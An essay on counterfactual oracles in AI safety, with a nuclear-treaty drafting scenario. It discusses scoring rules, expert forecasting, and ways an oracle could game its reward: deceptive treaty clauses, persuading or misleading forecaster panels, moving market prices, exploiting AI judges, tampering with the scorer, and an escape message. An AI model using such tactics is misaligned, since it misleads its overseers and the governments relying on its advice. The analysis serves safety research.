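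In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the blogger Dynomight compared conditional prediction markets to observational studies. People who choose to take a drug may differ from those who don't, so a difference in their health may not come from the drug. Likewise, governments that choose a policy may differ from those that reject it.

Dynomight returned to the subject in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), with a market on whether Dynomight would come out against the sweetener aspartame by 2027. A contract bought for $0.12 is refunded if Dynomight keeps the pseudonym. If Dynomight gives it up, the contract pays $1 if Dynomight has come out against aspartame and nothing otherwise. Even if the price were a flawless conditional probability, it would measure how likely that outcome is given that the pseudonym is gone, not what effect dropping the pseudonym would have.

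Others had raised this objection earlier. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes an imaginary 2016 US presidential election, complicated by the North Korean leader Kim Jong-Un, in which a society governed by futarchy makes the wrong choice. It concludes that such markets are useless to anyone who judges an action by what it would cause.

Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that he and others had already pointed out a solution, using prices conditional on random decisions. If a coin toss determines whether governments adopt the empty treaty, a signature is no longer evidence of good relations, and both forecasts are 2.5%. In 2022, Dynomight had also recommended a commitment to randomise. The two disagree about how much damage the flaw does without randomisation.

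Organisers need only let chance decide occasionally, but if they do so once in 1,000 cases and cancel the bets in the other 999, traders tie up their money for very little return. To avoid this, organisers can open 1,000 markets on different questions, let traders use the same money in all of them, and draw one question to be decided at random. For arms control, getting governments to obey the draw is the harder problem, as it is with the lottery after an erasure.

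Governments might instead promise to follow only the forecasts, so that their private knowledge about relations plays no part in the choice. Prices could still mislead before the market closes. Suppose draft A has a value of 60, while draft B is worth either 100 or 0 with equal probability, and a report on Wednesday will reveal which. Governments will adopt B if the report is favourable; otherwise they will adopt A, and the bets on B will lapse. On Monday a trader should be willing to pay almost 100 for B, because the bet counts only if B turns out to be worth 100. Anyone who took Monday's prices as estimates of the drafts' effects would rank B first, although its expected value is only 50.

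That distortion is gone by the close of trading on Friday. However, a promise to follow the forecasts gives forecasters power over the decision. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* bases its criticism on the difference between an ordinary prediction market, which has no causal effect, and a decision market, which helps determine what happens.

### When the forecast makes the choice

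Suppose one expert states the risk of a border clash under two drafts of a treaty, and governments adopt the draft with the lower stated risk. The true risks are 40% under draft A and 95% under draft B. After the deadline, the scorer grades the forecast for the adopted draft by its squared error. Nobody can check the forecast for the other draft.

An honest forecast of a risk p has an expected score of −p(1 − p).

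| Report | Draft adopted | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| A 40%, B 95% (honest) | A | −0.24 |
| A 99%, B 95% (false for A) | B | −0.0475 |

The expert does better by lying about A, because a clash under B is almost certain and so easy to predict. Nobody will find out that the forecast for A was false.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), they showed that no symmetric scoring rule is "quasi-strictly proper" if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. A rule is symmetric if it treats the two outcomes alike, so that a forecast of 95% scores as well when the event happens as a forecast of 5% does when it doesn't. A rule is quasi-strictly proper if the expert does best only by getting the best option chosen and forecasting its result honestly. The expert may still lie about rejected options, as long as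 the lies don't change the choice.

Rare disasters are a partial exception. If every draft carries a risk below one half, the expected score, −p(1 − p), is highest for the safest draft, because it is also the most predictable. An expert choosing between drafts with war risks of 1% and 4% would expect scores of −0.0099 and −0.0384, and would steer governments towards the 1% draft. But a score based on the number of warheads or deaths could easily reward a predictable bad result over an uncertain good one.

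Chen and Kash (2011) studied decision makers who don't always take the option that looks best. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) sets out their model. The expert reports a table Q with the probability of each outcome o under each option i, while the expert's true beliefs are P. The decision maker has announced a rule D in advance, and D_i(Q) is the probability of choosing option i after the report Q. If S_{i,o}(Q) is the score when option i leads to outcome o, the expert expects

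V(Q, P) = Σ_i D_i(Q) · Σ_o P_{i,o} · S_{i,o}(Q)

The report affects both the expert's score and the probability of each choice, so the expert can use it to steer the decision towards options that are easy to score well on.

Dividing the score by the probability of the choice removes this influence. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) gives the formula as an ordinary proper score ŝ, scaled up by the inverse of the chosen option's probability:

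S_{i,o}(Q) = ŝ(Q_i, o) / D_i(Q)

The factor D_i(Q) then cancels, leaving the sum of the expert's ordinary expected scores for all the options. In the example, governments could adopt the draft with the lower stated risk 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time. An honest expert expects a score of −0.24 − 0.0475 = −0.2875, whichever draft is more likely to be adopted. An expert who claims a 99% risk for A expects −0.5881 − 0.0475 = −0.6356. Lying no longer raises the expected score, because there is a 1% chance that governments will adopt A anyway, in which case the scorer would multiply the penalty by 100.

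Every option needs some chance of adoption. If D_i(Q), the probability of adopting option i, is zero, nobody ever tests the forecast for that option, and no multiplier can make up for that. According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), strict honesty about all the options requires a random rule that gives each of them a positive probability. Governments would therefore have to be willing to follow the rule even when it selected the worse treaty.

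In an erased episode, nobody reads the oracle's report, so D can't depend on Q, and the oracle has no decision to steer. It would give honest conditional forecasts for any draft that governments might adopt. But if governments choose a draft for their own reasons, those forecasts are confounded in the same way as the 1.6% and 3.4%. They would be forecasts of the treaty's effect only if the draft were chosen at random in the erased episodes.

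### Why good advice needs a stake

People often want a recommendation rather than a full table of forecasts. Oesterheld and Conitzer studied which scoring rules keep an expert's recommendations honest, and why those rules give the expert a stake in the outcome. The reason follows from the family of scoring rules that Armstrong and O'Rourke used.

Let u be 1 if peace lasts and 0 if there is a war. The expert recommends a treaty and states a probability q that peace will last under it. The scorer pays

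S(q, u) = g(q) + (u − q) · g′(q)

where g is convex. For any treaty, honesty about q earns an expected g(q). The expert therefore recommends the treaty with the highest g(q), which is the safest treaty only if g rises with q. The squared error corresponds to g(q) = q² − q, which falls until q reaches one half and then rises. In the example of the border clash, it ranks a 5% chance of peace above a 60% chance.

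The function g(q) = q² increases over the whole range from 0 to 1. An honest expert expects a score of 0.9801 for recommending a treaty with a 99% chance of peace and 0.9216 for one with a 96% chance, so the expert recommends the safer treaty, as people want. But the rule gives a score of 2q − q² if peace lasts and −q² if it doesn't. With q = 0.99, the expert gets about 1 for peace and −0.98 for war.

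The gap between these two payments is g′(q), the slope of g. If the slope were zero everywhere, the expert would receive the same payment for every recommendation and would have no reason to prefer a good treaty to a bad one. Any rule that rewards good advice through its results must therefore pay the expert more when the results are good.

A stake in the outcome is usually welcome in a human adviser. A counterfactual oracle is meant to have no such stake when somebody reads its answer, so rewarding it for the outcome of advice that people followed would undo the design. Its stake would be in the value of u that the scorer records rather than in peace itself, so it would gain from anything that raised that value, including the escape message *e*. The lottery over drafts also gives the oracle a stake, but only after an erasure, when nobody reads its answer.

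There are ways to offset a stake or avoid one:

- Boutilier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), considers experts who already care which decision people make, and designs scoring rules that still lead them to report their true beliefs. In the simplest case, the decision maker subtracts the expert's private benefit from the payment. This requires knowing how much the expert values each decision, which people may not know about an oracle.

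- *Joint Scoring Rules* has two or more experts compete for a fixed total, so that one can gain only what another loses. For each option, the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast. If one expert claims a 99% risk for draft A and a rival honestly says 40%, governments adopt A and the liar scores 0.35 less than the rival on average. Neither gains by steering towards a predictable draft, because the other would score just as well on it. The total of the rewards doesn't depend on the outcome either. But people read both answers in the episodes that determine the rewards, so two oracles in this contest would lose the protection of the erasure.

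- *Beyond Self-Resolution* describes a score for recommendations that works whether or not people follow them. If v(a, y) is the value of action a when the world turns out to be in state y, the scorer waits to see y and pays v(a, y). Advice on whether to take an umbrella fits this scheme, because it rains or stays dry regardless of the advice, and people know how useful an umbrella is in either case. A treaty doesn't fit, because whether there is a war depends on the treaty. The scorer would need a formula for how each treaty performs in each state of the world, and that is what people hoped to learn from the oracle.

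### Asking experts for causes

People could ask forecasters to estimate a treaty's effect directly instead of inferring it from conditional forecasts. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. They surveyed 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 superforecasters, and 109 of the experts and 39 of the superforecasters also completed a second survey. The experts needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

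The main question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median forecast was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters, and 10% among a separate sample of 401 members of the public. The experts' forecasts varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 1% to 18.5%.

The first survey, from March to May 2024, asked how participants would change this forecast if they knew that certain events would happen by 2030. Williams and colleagues warn that these answers don't represent causal effects. One participant treated an accidental nuclear detonation as a symptom of a more worrying world in general. About 15% of participants would lower their forecast after such an accident, some because it might shock governments into taking more care. The median participant in each group wouldn't change their forecast.

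The second survey, from June to August, covered 23 policies, and Williams and colleagues told participants to count only what each policy would cause. In their example, an arms control agreement between the United States and Russia, participants could lower their forecast because the agreement would leave fewer weapons available, but not because it would be a sign of better relations. The forecasts of 1.6% and 3.4% do not separate a policy's effects from what its adoption would indicate.

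All participants estimated the effects of six general policies:

- **Crisis network:** all nuclear-armed states join a secure network that lets their leaders talk directly.
- **Failsafe reviews:** each nuclear-armed state checks its own systems for ways that a false alarm, a malfunction or human error could lead to a launch.
- **AI limits:** the five permanent members of the UN Security Council agree on how to assess AI in nuclear command systems and suspend the high-risk uses.
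- **Test ban:** all nuclear-armed states ratify the treaty against nuclear test explosions.
- **Fissile material treaty:** the same five states, India and Pakistan stop producing uranium and plutonium for weapons.
- **End of sole authority:** the US president needs the approval of other senior officials to launch nuclear weapons.

The table gives the median estimates, first as a share of each participant's own forecast and then in percentage points.

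| Policy | Experts, share | Superforecasters, share | Experts, points | Superforecasters, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis network | 25% | 15% | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| AI limits | 20% | 7% | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Test ban | 10% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| End of sole authority | 10% | 3% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Fissile material treaty | 9% | 3% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | 2.00 | 0.30 |

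The experts' median estimate of the crisis network's effect is less than three times that of the fissile material treaty as a relative reduction in risk, but 85 times as large in percentage points. For the treaty, a 9% cut from the median forecast of 5% would be 0.45 points, but the median estimate was only 0.01 points. These figures don't match because each is the median of a different set of answers, and someone who expects a large relative cut may have started from a tiny risk.

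Participants thought governments would probably not adopt any of these policies. The median expert gave the crisis network a 15% chance of being in place within about three years of the original target date, and the median superforecaster gave it 10%. These figures rose to 25% and 18% when participants assumed that a non-profit had $500 million to promote it.

### Did the instruction work?

Both surveys included an arms agreement between the United States and Russia, so comparing their results gives a rough check. In the first survey, participants could treat an agreement as a sign of better relations. The median expert lowered the forecast by 20%, and the median superforecaster didn't change it. In the second, participants were supposed to ignore what an agreement suggested about relations. The experts' median reduction was again 20%, and the superforecasters' was 5%.

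If the instruction had removed a large bias, the second set of reductions should have been smaller than the first. It wasn't, but the comparison is weak. The first survey asked about any agreement limiting nuclear weapons or the systems that deliver them, including one between Russia and NATO. The second asked about a successor to New START, the US–Russian treaty that was due to expire in 2026. Different participants answered the two questions, and only 25 experts and 11 superforecasters gave usable estimates for the second.

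In their written explanations, some participants still treated policies as signals. One argued that failsafe reviews would show that countries understood the danger and were willing to cooperate. Another wrote that if China agreed to regular nuclear talks with the United States, that would indicate it saw more value in them. A policy's effect is hard to separate from what its adoption indicates, even in principle. A review might increase trust between governments, which would be a causal effect, but governments that already trust each other are also more likely to agree to one.

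Even careful forecasters can make mistakes with conditional probabilities. A forecast that makes no assumption about the treaty must lie between the forecast that assumes it and the forecast that assumes its absence, as 2.5% lies between 1.6% and 3.4%. Williams and colleagues removed answers that broke this rule or contradicted the participant's own explanation. These were fewer than 5% of the forecasts, but 50 of the 151 participants had at least one removed.

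The panel also had very few participants from eastern Europe or east Asia, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their list of policies may have favoured those that restrain nuclear forces. For policies on particular conflicts, a few people's answers could determine whether a policy appeared to raise or lower the risk. Reducing the role of low-yield weapons in US nuclear policy would lower the risk by 6% according to the median of 16 experts and raise it by 5% according to the median of 8 superforecasters.

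### Paying an oracle by a panel's estimates

Estimates like these could be used to reward an oracle for choosing from a list. Suppose people ask the oracle to name one of the six general policies. After an erasure, a new panel estimates the effect of all six without seeing the oracle's choice, and the scorer sets the reward to the median estimate for the policy the oracle named. If the panel gave the same estimates as the experts did in 2024, the reward would be 25 for the crisis network and 9 for the fissile material treaty. The scheme needs no treaty lottery and no cooperation from governments.

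It would also be affordable. Williams and colleagues paid participants an average of $525 before prizes, or about $79,000 in total. With an erasure probability of 1 in 1,000, that averages $79 per question, excluding the researchers' own costs.

Alternatively, the oracle could predict the panel's median for each policy and be scored by its squared error. Williams and colleagues gave their human participants a similar task, called reciprocal scoring, because nobody can check the main forecasts until 2045. Participants predicted the experts' median forecast of a nuclear catastrophe, and the superforecasters did this better than the experts themselves. As with the predicted drafting conference, the oracle's prediction would mainly save people time.

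The oracle does best to repeat the panel's mistakes. If panel members overrate the crisis network because they forget that some leaders might not answer a call, the oracle should overrate it too. The payment is the same whether or not governments ever build the network, so it can't be a reward for reducing risk. Waiting until 2045 wouldn't correct the estimates, because people will have seen only one history, with one set of policies.

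The scheme also works only for policies that people have written, because a panel would have to read a treaty drafted by the oracle before estimating its effect.

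## Can an answer lower the forecast without lowering the risk?

Suppose a panel reads a treaty that the oracle has drafted. The oracle can now increase its reward through its choice of text, because the text can change the forecasts that set the reward. A forecast may fall because the treaty would make war less likely or because the text misleads the forecasters, and the scorer records the same number in both cases.

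### The readers return

The argument goes as follows:

1. After an erasure, the scorer rewards the oracle for a fall in a forecast.
2. If every draft produces the same forecast, every draft has the same expected reward, as with the treaty that nobody reads. The oracle has a reason to prefer one draft only if the forecast depends on the draft.
3. Unless a draft tampers with the scoring program, it can affect the forecast only through forecasters who read it or learn what it contains, perhaps from a summary or from news of the negotiations.
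4. These forecasters are readers in an episode that brings a reward. The erasure was supposed to ensure that such an episode had no readers.
5. The oracle therefore does best to write whatever text lowers their forecasts the most, whether or not they are right.

Let Δ(o) be the true reduction in risk under draft o, and ε(o) the amount by which forecasters overestimate it. The recorded result is

W = Δ(o) + ε(o)

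and the oracle earns as much from a point of error as from a point of safety. If an honest draft lowers the risk by 0.2 points and forecasters judge it correctly, W is 0.2. If a useless draft convinces them that it lowers the risk by 0.5 points, W is 0.5, so the oracle writes the useless one. The escape message *e* becomes attractive again too, if any forecaster who reads it could help to release the oracle.

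This also does damage in the episodes without an erasure. The oracle writes its answer before the random draw, so governments read the same text that the panel would have read. In 999 episodes out of 1,000, they receive a treaty that the oracle wrote to impress forecasters, even though it has nothing to gain by misleading governments.

Other rewards that contestants proposed had the same problem. In one entry in *Contest*, the oracle names up to seven ingredients for a new material, people auction the rights to it, and the score rises with the price. Another contestant replied that, to score well, the oracle should invent something obviously very dangerous, so that several governments would bid to keep it from one another. In another entry, the oracle picks the passage in a set of AI safety proposals that most deserves more work, and researchers later rate the progress they made on it. The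 entrant conceded that this rewards apparent rather than actual insight. Armstrong answered that the problem will remain until people can measure actual insight.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms, depending on why the proxy and the goal diverge.

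The regressional form can occur without manipulation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with skill, so the tallest candidates are usually not the best players. Similarly, when a draft gets an unusually high estimate, the panel's mistakes probably account for part of it.

Suppose people have written 50 drafts, so that the oracle only chooses among them and can't influence the panel. The true reductions vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and the panel's errors vary with one of 0.2. Let M be a draft's estimated effect and G its true effect, both measured from the average draft. If both G and the errors follow normal distributions and are independent, then

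𝔼(G | M) = 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²) · M = 0.2 · M

The top estimate among 50 drafts will be about 0.5 points above average, but only 0.1 points of that is real improvement. Choosing that draft still does some good, and people who know how large the errors usually are can discount the apparent gain by four fifths. *Embedded Agency* calls this form of the problem the easiest to beat for that reason.

The discount depends on very large errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, in which the measure is the goal plus an error, with other distributions. If very large errors are more common than very large true effects (the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal), the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers. Among the highest-rated treaties, a higher rating would then suggest a worse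 treaty. A panel's errors could well follow this pattern, since most drafts contain small misjudgements and a few contain a loophole that makes the agreement worthless.

In the extremal form, choosing for a high score leads to unfamiliar cases where the proxy no longer has its usual relationship to the goal. In the causal form, an intervention breaks the link between them. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a builder who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, and puts up so many that they change the wind.

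The adversarial form involves another agent with its own aims. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a story from colonial India that may not be true. In the story, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

### Five clauses that would score well

An oracle that drafts its own treaty is another agent responding to a reward, so every trick it uses on the panel is adversarial in this sense. The tricks differ in how they lower the forecast without lowering the risk, and the other forms describe most of those differences.

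The simplest way for an answer to lower the forecast without lowering the risk is persuasive wording. A preamble might read, "The parties recall that no two states bound by such an agreement have ever exchanged nuclear strikes." This commits nobody to anything, and it is equally true of states with no agreement, because no two states have ever exchanged nuclear strikes. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of move metric manipulation, because it changes the measure and nothing else.

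A clause can also look strict when nobody can check it: "Each party shall hold no more than 100 warheads, including those in storage, and shall confirm the number by letter every year." Forecasters may have learned from past agreements that lower limits go with lower risk. But governments negotiated those limits with each other and usually insisted on some way to verify them. In the extremal form, an oracle can write a limit far below any that governments have accepted, without the inspections that made the earlier limits meaningful.

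Other clauses would lower the forecast by changing what forecasters later see. One example is "The parties shall keep all false alarms confidential and settle them in a joint commission." Forecasters learn about the risk partly from reports of near misses, so fewer reports would tend to lower the forecast even if there were just as many false alarms. A careful forecaster would allow for the secrecy, but would have to guess by how much. This is the causal form, because the clause interferes with a link in the chain from the risk to the forecast.

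If the scorer compares forecasts with and without the treaty, the oracle can also make the alternative look worse. A draft could include the clause "Each signatory shall treat another's failure to ratify within one year as preparation for a first strike." Suppose that under an ordinary, useless treaty the risk is 2% whether or not it is ratified, so W = m_N − m_T is zero. If the threat raises the risk without ratification to 3%, W rises to one percentage point, although ratifying leaves the world no safer than before. This fits the cobra story almost exactly, because the treaty creates the danger that it then gets credit for removing. In the typical case, as Manheim and Garrabrant describe it, the agent changes something that the people offering the reward had assumed would stay constant.

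The last trick is to narrow what counts as the event: "A detonation shall count as a nuclear attack only if both governments confirm that it was deliberate." If the forecasting question relies on official statements, and governments would confirm only half of all attacks, a 2% forecast falls to 1%. This is metric manipulation again, since the risk of an attack hasn't changed. People can and should prevent it by fixing the definition in the question beforehand, but this doesn't help with the other four clauses.

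These examples are crude so that a reader can see how they work, and a competent forecaster would notice most of them. A real draft could run to hundreds of pages and combine many weaker versions of them. How much that would matter depends on how much a text can influence its readers.

### How persuasive are AI systems?

The best recent evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 0–100 scale, chatted by text with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

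The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters returned for coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI system would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI system's lead over them |
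|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI system gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers.

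The AI systems probably led because they made more claims. They wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. To impress a panel, an oracle might therefore attach a long memorandum full of claims to its treaty.

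These results don't show that an AI system could fool forecasters. The experts in the experiments were persuaders, and the people they persuaded were ordinary online participants with nothing to lose by changing their minds. Forecasters on a panel would have track records to protect and more time to check claims. They would also read a document instead of talking with the AI system, so the system couldn't respond to their doubts. Knowledge seems to have helped a little, since the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Also, a shift in agreement with a policy can't be converted into a shift in the probability of war.

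The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading helps if the forecast is read after a year's wait and forecasters don't look at the draft again, but not if the panel gives its estimates on the day it reads the draft.

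Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example conversations from their study. Under the policy of the UK AI Security Institute, which supported the research, they can't share the rest, partly because people could use conversations labelled with their persuasive effect to train persuasive AI systems. A treaty scheme with a panel would produce this kind of data in every erased episode, since it would record both a text and how much it changed its readers' views.

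### Moving a market price

If the scorer took its forecasts from a prediction market, someone could lower the forecast by placing bets, even if the treaty convinced nobody. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested whether bets can manipulate prices on Manifold, a site where users bet with a play currency that they could turn into donations to charity. They chose 817 markets and randomly assigned each to a bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, a bet that lowered it by 5 points, or no bet.

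The bets opened a gap of 10 points between the raised and the lowered markets, and traders did not quickly correct it. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Each shift cost at most $2, because Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than 200 units of the currency ($2) to move.

Their explanation is that traders learn from prices. In their model, a trader who believed that an event had probability π sees the price p and changes the estimate to

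λp + (1 − λ)π

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the trader trusts the market. Suppose a false bet pushes the price from 50% to 55%. With λ = 0.5, a trader who believed 50% now believes 52.5%, and has less reason to bet the price back down. If λ is 1, the price never recovers.

After a week, markets with at least the median number of traders had undone 33% of the shift, and the others 17%. Markets on questions that also appeared on Metaculus had undone 47%, and the rest 23%. That second difference is only weakly significant, but it fits the model, because another source of forecasts gives traders less reason to trust the price. In a later experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi made bets averaging about $16 in 110 real-money markets on the same site and found broadly similar results over about a week.

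Older evidence is more reassuring. Rasooly and Rozzi cite an experiment in which the effect of bets on racehorses vanished within about 20 minutes, although the experimenter cancelled the bets shortly after making them. Their own sample also contained few markets with prices close to zero, because those prices cost more to move, and a question about nuclear war would usually be priced in that range. But if a treaty's true effect is only 0.2 points, even a small fraction of a 5-point shift would exceed it.

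An oracle in a box can't place bets, but it could draft a treaty that gives someone else a reason to bet, such as a government whose reputation depends on the treaty. Politicians have often bet on themselves to make their chances of winning look better.

### Summaries and surprise panels

Giving the forecasters a neutral summary instead of the draft would keep persuasive wording from them. But a person who writes the summary after an erasure has to read the draft, so the oracle needs to influence that person instead.

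A short summary also offers less protection than it may seem to. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to about 50 words per message and a human writing speed. The systems lost their lead over the coached debaters but were still as persuasive as them, and the debaters had shifted agreement by almost ten points.

A standard form would be safer. A form with ten questions about matters such as warhead limits and inspections, each with eight possible answers, would carry 30 bits. That is about as much as six random letters, which leaves little room for rhetoric. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a similar limit for the low-bandwidth oracle: estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. People still see the answer in an episode that brings a reward, so the protection comes from the form's small size.

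Even with the form, the oracle can still give a false impression through its choice of clauses. The limit of 100 warheads would get the best possible mark for strictness. A threat against states that fail to ratify might not appear on the form, and the oracle would benefit from putting its worst clauses in areas the form doesn't cover. If the oracle fills in the form itself, the answers don't even have to match the treaty.

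Another precaution is to choose the panel only after the oracle has answered, so that it can't tailor its text to a particular person or offer anyone a bribe by name. But a text can persuade without being personal. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI systems had a significant lead on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 participant subgroups examined.

The median follows the majority of the panel. If a draft misleads each member independently with the same probability, a larger panel therefore helps only when that probability is below one half.

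| Chance of misleading one member | Chance of misleading the median of 13 | Chance of misleading the median of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | almost 0% |
| 60% | 77% | 98% |

A contest entry on neglected forum comments adds the idea of hiding the oracle's choice among others. Judges score the comment the oracle picked and a few random ones without knowing which is which. This works because the oracle wrote none of the comments. Hiding the choice prevents judges from deferring to the oracle, but a text written by the oracle can still persuade them.

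### Forecasters who predict each other

Nobody can observe a treaty's true effect, so a scorer can't penalise forecasters who let a draft mislead them. Reciprocal scoring, the method from the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, instead scores forecasters on how closely they predict another panel's median forecast. The hope is that the best way to predict what other careful people will conclude is to judge the question carefully oneself.

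Reciprocal scoring is reasonable when nobody has written the question to mislead. The policies in the survey came from researchers who had no stake in the estimates. But when the oracle writes the draft, both panels read the same text, and if it misleads both, reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for sharing the other panel's mistakes.

Suppose a forecaster sees that the treaty requires inspectors to give 90 days' notice, which leaves enough time to hide warheads. She concludes that the treaty would not reduce the risk. But she expects most of the other panel to overlook the clause, so that the panel's median estimate is a reduction of one percentage point. Under the squared error, she expects to score −1 if she answers zero and 0 if she answers one point, so she does better by repeating an estimate she thinks is wrong.

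If the other panel hasn't read the draft, its median doesn't depend on the draft, and predicting the median gives no information about which treaty is best. A more promising arrangement gives the other panel several months and a team of arms inspectors. Forecasters would then have to predict the verdict of people who are likely to find the 90-day clause. That raises the standard the oracle has to meet, but it also makes the oracle's reward depend on what this careful panel believes.

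Two panels that predict each other have a further weakness, because any number can be a good answer if each expects the other to give it. A draft treaty could supply that number in its preamble. If the preamble claims that the treaty will halve the risk of war, forecasters who don't believe this may still answer 50% because they think others are most likely to pick it.

### AI forecasters as judges

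AI forecasters could replace all the human readers in the erased episodes. For each draft treaty, a forecaster would read the text, estimate the treaty's effect, record a probability and delete the text. The forecaster can't release the oracle, and people can run a fresh copy of the forecaster for every draft, so one draft can't influence how the next is judged.

An AI judge's record of accurate forecasts is weak evidence that it can reliably score an oracle's answers, because the record comes from ordinary questions, which nobody wrote to deceive it. Suppose the judge badly overrates only one treaty draft in 10,000. Testing it on 300 drafts would have a 97% chance of finding no such mistake. An oracle that can search through a billion drafts would have about 100,000 of them to choose from.

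*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this can happen with reward models, which are programs trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. If good answers tend to be longer because they contain more information, the program may learn to reward length. A system trained to score highly then writes longer answers that are no better. An AI judge of treaties might similarly learn to associate long annexes on inspection with good agreements, and an oracle would then add such annexes even if they didn't reduce the risk.

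The models in that paper were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, but the paper warned that more capable systems might one day do so.

When Wei Dai proposed predicting forum posts, he suggested avoiding this danger by scoring each prediction with a simple measure of its similarity to the actual post. Such a measure is available when the task is to match a text, but no simple formula can calculate how much a treaty reduces the risk of war, so the judge of a treaty has to be complicated.

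Using several different AI judges and taking the lowest estimate would make an attack harder, since a draft would have to fool all of them. How much harder depends on whether the judges make different mistakes, and judges that were trained on the same books and news reports may share many. A similar doubt came up in *Contest*, in a discussion about comparing several oracles' answers. One contestant expected honest oracles to agree because there is only one true answer. Another asked whether lying oracles might also agree, because there may be only one most profitable way to lie.

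Even a perfectly sealed judge protects people only during the erasure. In every other episode, the governments that asked for the draft treaty read it, and that draft was chosen for its success with the judge, even if it succeeded because of the judge's mistakes.

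## Would a trained system care only about the erased episodes?

Every argument so far has assumed an oracle whose only aim is to maximise its reward R. People would have to train such a system, and during training they would see only how well its answers scored. Two systems with the same scores can have different aims, and the difference may appear only when someone reads an answer.

### Learning from a random sample

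In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai restates the design in machine learning terms. An erasure means only that the current episode becomes a training example, and a program later adjusts the oracle so that its answer would have been closer to the true outcome. This is ordinary supervised learning with two changes. Training never ends, so the oracle can keep up with a changing world, and the random choice of whether to train on an episode is made only after the oracle has answered.

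In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano explains the value of the late draw. Systems often fail because the cases they meet in use differ from the ones in their training data. If any case may become a training example, and the learner can't foresee which will, the training cases can't differ noticeably from the others. A learner that does well on the training cases must then do well on the others.

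That guarantee is about averages, so it is a poor defence against a single disastrous answer. Suppose the oracle starts writing the escape message *e*. With an erasure probability of 1 in 100, there is a 99% chance that a person reads the first such message. Training can correct the oracle only after one is erased, and on average people would read 99 of them before that.

### Incentives and selection

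Christiano raised a more basic objection during a discussion in *Contest*. The usual defence of the design is that manipulation doesn't help an oracle get a high reward, so an oracle that is trying to get a high reward won't manipulate. He wanted an argument about the training instead, showing that it could produce a system that doesn't manipulate and that it will find such a system. The usual defence describes only the best behaviour for a system that pursues R, but training may produce a system that pursues something else and has scored just as well.

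In the comments under Wei Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the score, so an oracle might look for ways to tamper with it. Wei Dai replied by distinguishing a system that tries to match the true outcome from one that tries to make the machine record a match. The two behave identically in every episode without tampering, so people can't distinguish them by their scores. He then realised that even the first system might try to change the outcome if it could get out of its box. People would need a system that tries to match the outcome but acts as though it couldn't affect it, even when it could, which he called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

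Whether training favours systems that look beyond the current episode depends on the method. A commenter named Ofer imagined a method that leaves a system unchanged after a success and replaces it with a random one after a failure. This method selects for long-term manipulation, even though it is applied to each episode separately. Suppose an honest system succeeds in 90% of episodes, while another uses its answers to make later questions easier and so succeeds in 99%. The honest system has a 0.003% chance of surviving 100 episodes, and the manipulative one has a 37% chance.

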